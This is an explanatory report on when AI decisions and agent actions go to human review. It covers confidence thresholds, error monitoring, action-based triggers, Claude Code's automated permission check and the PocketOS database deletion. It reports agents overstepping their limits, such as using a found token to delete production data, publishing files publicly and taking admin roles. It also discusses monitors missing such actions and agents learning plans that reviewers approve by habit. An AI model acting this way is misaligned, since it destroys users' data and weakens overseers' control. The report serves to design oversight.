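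Studies more often find that models are overconfident. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stated confidence was systematically too high, and Wang and colleagues found the same in three small open models. Fewer than 5% of those models' answers came with confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as correct ones. When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with a penalty for miscalibration, its calibration error fell, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones did not improve. Newer commercial models may do better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that answers from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models fit their stated confidence more closely, at least with the prompts it used.

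Measuring agreement between repeated answers takes more computation, because the model must answer each question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On a difficult four-option science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

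Ding also compared signals on 50 of the science questions with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Combining signals reduced the calibration error to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone. These are older models on very hard questions, so their error rates are a poor guide to windscreen claims, but the results do show that a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

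A separately trained estimator has the best results, but it needs labelled examples. Some of these estimators, called probes, read the model's internal activity. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of the small model Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while a probe reached 0.805. The same study reports 0.999 for agreement between ten answers, but it calculated this in retrospect, and Ding's results are a good reason not to expect a similar figure elsewhere. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe on a forecasting model had about half the calibration error of stated confidence (0.044 compared with 0.093), although both had an AUROC of about 0.76.

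In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested an estimator for deciding whether to send a content moderation case to a person. It combined the probabilities of the possible labels with the model's stated confidence and its reports of missing evidence or unclear policy. On about 900 text cases judged by GPT-4o mini, the best simple threshold referred 331 cases and cost $132, slightly more than the $127 cost of referring none. The estimator referred 148 and cost $38. On a second dataset, made up of videos, it helped some models and made no difference for others. Bachar and colleagues assumed that reviewers catch every error and set the number of errors in the test sets, so the dollar amounts don't carry over to other workplaces.

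The insurer already has thousands of labelled decisions from its silent run, so a trained estimator is the sensible starting point. The estimator should keep stated confidence as one input, because removing it raised costs by roughly 5–15% in the moderation study.

Leaving the referral decision to the language model is less reliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions and told them how accurate such predictions usually are. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A model trained specifically to apply this kind of weighting did so almost perfectly, but its share of correct decisions fell to about 84% without the accuracy information.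 The insurer can avoid this problem by having ordinary software compare the estimated probability with the threshold.

### Where thresholds fail

Even a perfectly calibrated system makes some errors with high confidence. In the insurer's safest group, 6,000 claims a day contain 30 errors. Reviewing all these claims would cost €30,000 and correct 21 errors worth €4,200 in total, so lowering the threshold is a poor way to catch them.

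A second model from another company is a limited check because models share mistakes. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered wrongly, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. Checking against something outside the model is stronger. Sánchez recommends that every statement in an answer cite the document that supports it. The insurer's software can then confirm that a clause exists and was in force on the date of the damage. It can't as easily confirm that the clause covers the damage, so people will find some confident errors only by checking a sample of the claims that the system never referred to them.

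Error estimates are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs because they come from familiar ones. Sánchez gave six leading models questions about a set of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole folder. Accuracy fell in all six, by 4 to 18 percentage points. The test had only 41 questions, all invented, and some of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded, but tidy test files are a common source of optimistic estimates. Trained estimators have the same problem. The forecasting probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions from an unfamiliar news source.

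The remedy is a separate novelty check that measures how much a claim differs from past claims, regardless of its confidence score. If the insurer refers every claim that is more unusual than 99% of past ones, it adds about 100 reviews on a normal day, most of them of odd but harmless claims. The check still misses a claim from a storm victim who reports a stained ceiling as a burst pipe, because that claim resembles past ones.

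A threshold can also serve some people worse than others even when the overall figures look fine. Suppose that 500 of the 3,000 claims in the 2% group come from people writing in a second language, and that the system gets 6% of those wrong and 1.2% of the rest. Each part then contains 30 errors, and the group's overall error rate is the 2% that the system predicts. The system refers none of the 500 second-language claims for review, although they contain half the errors and reviewing them would pay for itself.

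The insurer can measure and correct calibration separately for such groups, but this requires enough labelled claims from each one. In a sample of 100, only about four errors separate a 2% error rate from a 6% one. The insurer may also not know who belongs to a group, or the law may restrict how it uses that information. Once the estimates are accurate, the system will refer more of these claims, and the claimants will wait longer. Raising their threshold would shorten the wait but leave more errors uncorrected. A clearer claim form or a good translation addresses the cause of the errors.

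### Doubtful cases and failing systems

An estimate can be uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous or because the system has seen few similar cases. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority what an AI system that prescribes drugs should show them when it escalates a case. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted a summary of the options and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the system had little experience with similar patients, 47% wanted no recommendation and 37% wanted the summary of options. The argument for withholding a recommendation is that people tend to follow one even when it is wrong.

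Two thirds of the clinicians surveyed also said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism that stops the agent and sends doubtful cases to a clinician. They used a five-point scale to compare the safety of agents that escalate with that of an agent that never does. They gave a calibrated agent 3.7 and an uncalibrated one 2.1, which suggests that they consider a badly calibrated threshold worse than none. Even for refills of low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients, only 23.5% supported letting an agent prescribe without a clinician's approval. Most respondents came from a single hospital system. They gave opinions about imagined cases, so the survey measures what clinicians would accept rather than what makes patients safer.

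Only 5% of the clinicians thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold, while about 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body. Their reluctance to leave the decision to the companies makes sense, because the threshold determines how many errors other people bear. At the insurer, a senior manager who answers for wrongful refusals should approve the threshold, even if an engineer calculates it.

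A reviewer can decide a single doubtful claim on its own, but when a system's reliability is falling, someone has to decide what to do about thousands of claims together. Referring them one at a time may hide the pattern. LaRocco and colleagues point out that total uncertainty cannot distinguish a deteriorating model from a run of difficult cases. The number of referrals cannot distinguish them either. If it doubles overnight, something has changed, but a policy rewrite can double the errors without changing the number of referrals.

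The insurer therefore needs to track actual errors, which it can do with a cumulative-sum chart, a tool from industrial quality control. Each day, reviewers check 100 random claims from those the system decided alone, at a cost of €500. If 1% of these decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they find 0.7 errors a day on average. The chart shows a running total that goes up each day by the number of errors found, then down by 1, but never below zero. The total stays near zero in normal times, but if the error rate doubles to 2%, reviewers find an average of 1.4 errors a day and the total tends to climb. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 6.

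| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

No single day is alarming, but the reviewers found 13 errors in eight days when they would normally find five or six. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every 15 months. The chart takes about 14 days to detect a doubling of the error rate and about 6 days to detect a tripling. A doubling adds 90 errors a day to the claims that the system decides alone. These errors cost €18,000 a day, so a 14-day delay is expensive. Checking a larger sample of 400 claims a day would shorten the delay and add only €1,500.

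The alarm should go to a person with the power to hold a whole class of claims, and it needs its own entry on the intervention list. That person first checks whether the errors share a clause, a district or a type of damage. If they do, she can hold those claims while the rest continue. Otherwise, she can send more claims to review until developers have found the cause and recalibrated the scores. If all the error probabilities had doubled, the 3,000 claims in the 2% group would now be at 4%, above the threshold, and reviewing them would take another 300 hours a day, so she needs a fallback if the insurer doesn't have those hours.

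The chart counts only the errors that reviewers find. If the error rate doubles while the catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, reviewers still find 0.7 errors a day and the chart's total stays near zero. The insurer should therefore test its reviewers regularly with claims whose correct outcome it knows.

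## Deciding which actions of an AI agent need a person

The insurer's system described so far only decides claims. Suppose the insurer also runs an AI agent that settles simple claims from start to finish. It reads the file, writes to the claimant, books a repair firm, pays the bill and closes the claim. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to send an email or delete a file. A confidence threshold is a poor way to decide which of these actions need a person.

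Some actions may need a person's approval even when the agent is confident, because they can't be undone. In principle, comparing the cost of a review with the expected loss it prevents covers these actions by setting a very low threshold for the chance of error. Suppose wrongly deleting a folder of claim files would cost an insurer €100,000, and a €5 review catches 70% of errors. The review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about 1 in 14,000. But the insurer would have to check about 42,000 similar deletions without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. It is simpler to have a person approve every permanent deletion.

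Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm. A €90 goodwill payment to an unhappy claimant may be sensible, but after 400 of them the agent has spent €36,000 that nobody budgeted for. The chance of an ordinary error also grows with the number of steps. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 60-step task has a 26% chance of at least one error.

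Finally, an agent can be confident that an action will work without having permission to take it. For example, it may correctly predict that a password it found in an old email will open the payment system, even though nobody allowed it to use that password.

### Triggers by type of action

The insurer can instead base triggers on what the agent is about to do.

| Trigger | What the software checks | Example at the insurer |
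|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Whether anyone can undo the action, and for how long | The agent tries to delete a claim file permanently |
| Spending limit | The payment and the total for the claim | A payment takes the total for one claim above €500 |
| Reach outside the permitted environment | The destination, compared with a list of approved systems | The agent tries to send photographs of a claimant's home to an unlisted website |
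| New access rights | Whether the action needs a permission that did not come with the task | The agent tries to log in with a manager's password |
| Repeated failure | The number of failed or blocked attempts | The bank rejects the same payment three times |
| Cumulative effect | Running totals across claims, agents and days | Goodwill payments pass €2,000 in one day |

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the software around the agent. Nobody can recall a sent email, but the insurer can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments for an hour. These delays make some actions reversible, so fewer actions need approval in advance.

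Spending limits need to cap the total as well as each payment, because an agent can otherwise pay a €1,200 bill in three parts of €400. If ten agents work in parallel, each may stay within its own limit while together they spend far too much. The insurer should therefore track the totals in software that all the agents' payments pass through.

Repeated failure matters because an agent that can't complete a step may try another method, which may be more dangerous.

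### One tool call in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check replaces most of the requests. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

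Suppose an engineer at the insurer asks Claude Code to analyse last month's storm claims and save a report on the company's shared drive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers that the agent's tool calls pass through. In the first, fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

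The second tier allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, where the engineer can review the changes through version control. Everything else, including the upload to the shared drive, goes to the third tier, in which a separate language model checks the action before it happens.

Now suppose the upload fails and the agent tries to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The checking model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block the call if in doubt. If it flags the call, it examines it again with step-by-step reasoning. It applies more than twenty rules against actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, reach into untrusted systems, or bypass review and affect other people's work. It also considers exceptions and what the user authorised. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's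 explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve the call.

The engineer asked for a shared drive, not a public website, so the check should block the call. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. It might save the report in the project folder or ask the engineer what to do. Anthropic says that almost the same thing happened inside the company, and that the agent asked the user after it was blocked. The check is designed never to approve data leaks like this one, so a user who does want to publish the report must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

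Two more cases from inside Anthropic match other triggers in the table. In one, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the process. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying the same forbidden thing, and the limit of twenty catches one that mixes forbidden actions with permitted ones.

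Mistaken blocks also count towards these limits. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a session of 5,000 harmless calls would reach twenty blocks on average, so an insurer that runs agents for days might prefer to count blocks per hour.

The check also misses dangerous actions. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. In a later company test, the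 check blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison considers auto mode better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the other 11% got through.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An insurer would also need to add its own triggers, because the default rules don't cover spending or effects that build up over many sessions.

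### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examines how much people let the company's agents do alone. It draws on 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software and on hundreds of thousands of Claude Code sessions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data and did not read the underlying conversations.

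Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. The researchers interpret this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

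On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
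| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic uses these results to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It says such rules would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells agents that are more useful when they run longer without interruption.

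The argument against approving every action is stronger than the argument for relying on interruptions. The study counts interruptions but does not measure whether they came in time or prevented harm, and most of the common reasons in the table have little to do with danger. Experienced users may also differ from new ones in other ways, since people who dislike the tool stop using it. Half of the customers' tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it, whereas an insurer can't test a payment in the same way.

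The study also provides good evidence for a narrower requirement, that a person approve only irreversible actions. About 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so if an agent made 1,000 calls a day, a person would approve about 8 of them. The share would be higher at an insurer, whose agent sends letters and payments, but a person there still wouldn't need to approve every search and draft.

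### When to ask for missing information

An agent may also need a person because it lacks a fact, such as the date a pipe burst. The date may be in the claim file, so the agent can either search for it or ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice with a mathematical model in which several agents share one person.

Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search for that information or do other work on the task, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Delay, searches, interruptions and answers each carry a penalty. In the model, these penalties and the chances of success are assumed to be known, and every answer is assumed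 to be correct, whether it comes from the person or a search.

Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. In one example, there is a 60% chance that they do, and if so, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The probability that the next search succeeds falls with each failure as follows:

| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
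| Chance that the next one succeeds | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The agent asks a person when it reaches the first, then keeps searching until it reaches the second.

The second threshold is easier to calculate. Suppose a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1 and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search saves the answer and the wait, worth 3 in total, so searching is worthwhile while

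chance of success × 3 > 0.1, or chance of success > 3.3%.

The agent should therefore stop after five failures and simply wait.

The first threshold depends on the penalty for interrupting the person with a question. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. At 8, it should ask after three failed searches, and at 60, after six. At 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would afterwards, because a successful search can still avoid the interruption.

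An agent may have reason to ask a person sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has to compare repair estimates, it can do so while the person finds the date, but searching for the date itself would delay the comparison. In a version of the model where one search settles whether the records contain the answer, adding one unit of other work can raise the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, even though the agent is following the optimal policy. A manager who judges agents by how rarely they ask may therefore reward them for searching when they should ask.

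With several agents, which question a person should answer first depends on all the tasks together. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer the urgent one first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should start with the less urgent question while the agent with the urgent one searches the records. In 864 synthetic cases, a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

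These thresholds work better for cases where an agent lacks information than for cases where its actions are dangerous. An agent in the model can't finish its task until it has the right answer, so it never guesses. A real agent may guess after one failure and act on that guess, and the insurer needs action-based triggers for that case.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent acting on a guess deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It found that some login credentials did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume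 at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's software carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds, so a user relying on interrupting the agent would have had almost no chance to stop it.

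The most obvious missing trigger is one for irreversible actions. A person should have had to confirm the deletion. A trigger for new access rights would have fired earlier, when the agent tried to use a token that nobody had given it for the task.

PocketOS instead had a written rule which, according to Crane, told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane later questioned the agent, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The command itself is enough to show that the rule did not trigger human intervention. The rule failed because no software enforced it.

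Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on whether tokens could be restricted, and each side has an interest in where the blame falls. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear.

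Railway later recovered the data, but for more than 30 hours Crane did not know whether it could. During that time, customers whose bookings had vanished were arriving at rental firms to collect their cars.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. Railway chose a delay instead. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and it now does the same for commands sent by other software. The delay still lets ordinary automated scripts delete data without waiting for a person, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake within two days. For a production database, the insurer could reasonably require both.

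The safeguard belongs in the system that carries out the action. If an insurer's payment software accepts any request with a valid token, a spending limit in the agent's instructions won't reliably prevent payments above it.

### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial sector, released a design called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026, together with financial institutions and technology companies. Under SAFR, every action must pass a checkpoint after the agent decides on it and before it is executed.

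*MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes four components. The first confirms that the action comes from a registered agent. The second, a repository of controls, holds the institution's rules, including legal requirements and limits set by users. The third compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The fourth records every decision in a log that reveals tampering.

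At the insurer, the agent might propose to pay a repair firm €700 and attach the builder's invoice as evidence. The checkpoint would confirm which agent sent the request, find that the payment exceeds the €500 limit, and escalate it to a claims handler before any money moved. If the same request came from an unregistered agent, the checkpoint would stop it before checking the amount.

SAFR lets the institution set its own rules, so the insurer has to decide whether €500 is the right limit. IMDA, Singapore's authority for information technology and media, gives more specific guidance. Its framework for AI agents in general calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that approval still works.

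Financial institutions don't have to adopt SAFR. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS made no commitment when asked whether it could become compulsory, Fintech News Singapore reports. The regulator plans to finalise separate guidelines on AI risk management soon, which will cover agents. The draft, published in November 2025, deals with oversight by boards and senior managers, risk management and controls throughout a system's life.

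## Making human review catch errors

Sending a €700 repair bill to a claims handler prevents a wrong payment only if she notices the error. In the claims example, we have so far assumed that reviewers catch 70% of errors, but measured catch rates vary widely and some are much lower.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the €700 bill is for a roof that was already leaking before the storm. To catch this, the handler needs information such as dated photographs and the weather record for the address. She also needs the six minutes that a proper review takes, enough knowledge of roofs to tell storm damage from wear, and the authority to refuse the payment. She needs a reason to disagree as well, because objecting creates work for her, and approving the bill is easier if her manager counts closed files per hour.

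Gaube and colleagues divide these needs between monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works if the relevant signs are available and the overseer detects and correctly interprets them. Intervention works if she is able and willing to act and some available action would address the risk. These distinctions are useful because different failures can lead to the same wrong approval. The photographs may be missing from the file, the handler may overlook them among 40 attachments, or she may mistake old moss for storm damage. Training would help her recognise moss but wouldn't solve the problem of missing photographs.

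Approval requests from AI agents often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31. The requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

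The software has to enforce the reviewer's authority. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible. At the insurer, the handler's refusal should stop the payment rather than only add a note to the file.

EU law covers most of these needs for high-risk systems. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider to supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch, so the deployer has to work out both.

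Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If two reviewers each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. The real figure is probably lower because both may miss the same difficult errors, and a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may check less carefully.

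### A dangerous command among routine requests

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people caught a dangerous command when reviewing permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

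The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

The testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Adding a tester's review to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

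In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, which describe the work it intends to do. Neither figure measures how often people catch errors. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people think more carefully about a plan than about a single command. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

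The experiment has several limitations. The testers worked in a test environment, where a wrong approval couldn't damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live database. The result covers only one altered text prompt per session. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over a session, because testers who approve quickly also get through more requests. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed better. Chance is a smaller concern, because with 1,053 testers the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 12% to 16%.

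Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far, and that an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

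Yan's participants had an easier task. They had just judged examples of the kinds of consequences involved, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and they made only 18 decisions. The two studies suggest that the catch rate depends heavily on the task and how the software presents it, so the insurer can't use either study's figure to estimate how its own handlers would do.

### What a low catch rate does to the threshold

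The insurer can still use these figures to see how much depends on the catch rate. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the cost rule becomes

p × 0.136 × €200 > €5, which gives p > 18.4%.

The threshold therefore rises from 3.6% to about 18%. The table applies different catch rates to the insurer's day of 10,000 claims. It compares reviewing only the 200 claims that have a 35% chance of error to also reviewing the 800 that have a 5% chance. Without review, errors cost €40,000 a day.

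| Catch rate | Threshold | Daily cost with 200 reviews | Daily cost with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (claims example) | 3.6% | €31,200 | €29,600 |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | 4.2% | €32,600 | €31,800 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 18% | €39,100 | €42,000 |
| 5% (the testers after 50 or more requests) | 50% | €40,300 | €43,900 |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing 1,000 claims costs €2,000 a day more than reviewing none. Sending reviewers more claims to make up for the errors they miss would make matters worse, because each additional review costs as much as before and prevents less harm. If long sessions also make reviewers less attentive, the extra claims could lower the catch rate on all the others.

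The insurer should instead refer only the 200 most doubtful claims, which leaves about 190 errors a day. That is too many without other safeguards, such as software that checks the cited clauses and a delay before payment. Handlers could decide the 200 doubtful claims themselves, because the system has a 35% chance of error on each and so adds little.

Weak review can still be worth its cost when an error does great harm. Suppose the insurer values the harm of wrongly leaving a family without heating at €2,000, and handlers catch 13.6% of wrong refusals. Review is then worth its cost when the chance that a refusal is wrong exceeds about 1.8%. But even if handlers reviewed every refusal, about 86 in 100 wrong ones would still go out. The insurer could protect these families better by paying for an emergency repair before it settles the rest of the claim.

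### Why people accept a wrong answer

People who work with automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. An insurer that lets claims handlers approve an AI suggestion with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it is therefore likely to catch fewer errors.

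*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists did realistic work, examining the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In 12 observations, or 0.2%, a pathologist who was right without AI adopted its wrong answer. Their accuracy improved with AI more often than it declined.

That 0.2% is reassuring about the AI's overall effect, but it doesn't measure how often the pathologists accepted the AI's wrong answers. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases can mislead people in at most 1%, even if they follow it every time. The trial also found 81 observations in which the pathologist gave the same wrong answer as the AI but had been wrong without it too. Automation bias doesn't explain those errors, and more attention to the AI's mistakes might not have prevented them, because the pathologists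 would have needed better knowledge or evidence.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse.

Automation bias may be weaker when people know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. This is a reason to expect experienced claims handlers to catch more errors than Anthropic's testers.

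However, expertise doesn't guarantee careful approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

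Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much. Among the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. A difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The survey data are self-reported and don't show that knowledge makes anyone careless, but they don't support the idea that a warning is enough.

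Reviewers may also fail to notice that their attention has slipped. Through interviews and observation of everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could say afterwards that they had paid less attention, but did not always notice it at the time. The insurer therefore can't measure its catch rate by asking handlers whether they are still checking properly.

### The case against relying on review

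*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green disputes this assumption and argues that the policies do further harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. At the insurer, a director might approve an unreliable claims system because a handler signs every refusal. If a claimant is wrongly refused, the company that sold the system can blame the handler who signed the refusal. Green proposes relying mainly on institutional oversight, rather than individual reviewers, to control government algorithms.

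*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it, so she begins to approve requests by habit. Over time, she also loses practice in the work she is supposed to judge.

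Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, it may start producing confident, simplified plans that tired people approve quickly. Those plans would then make careful review harder.

A search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. Mitchell and colleagues make this distinction in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also accept that better explanations and logs help, but say these will not solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation closely and a wrong explanation can mislead her.

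*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives this reply some support. It tested a new interface that showed the requirements of a task and the assumptions an agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

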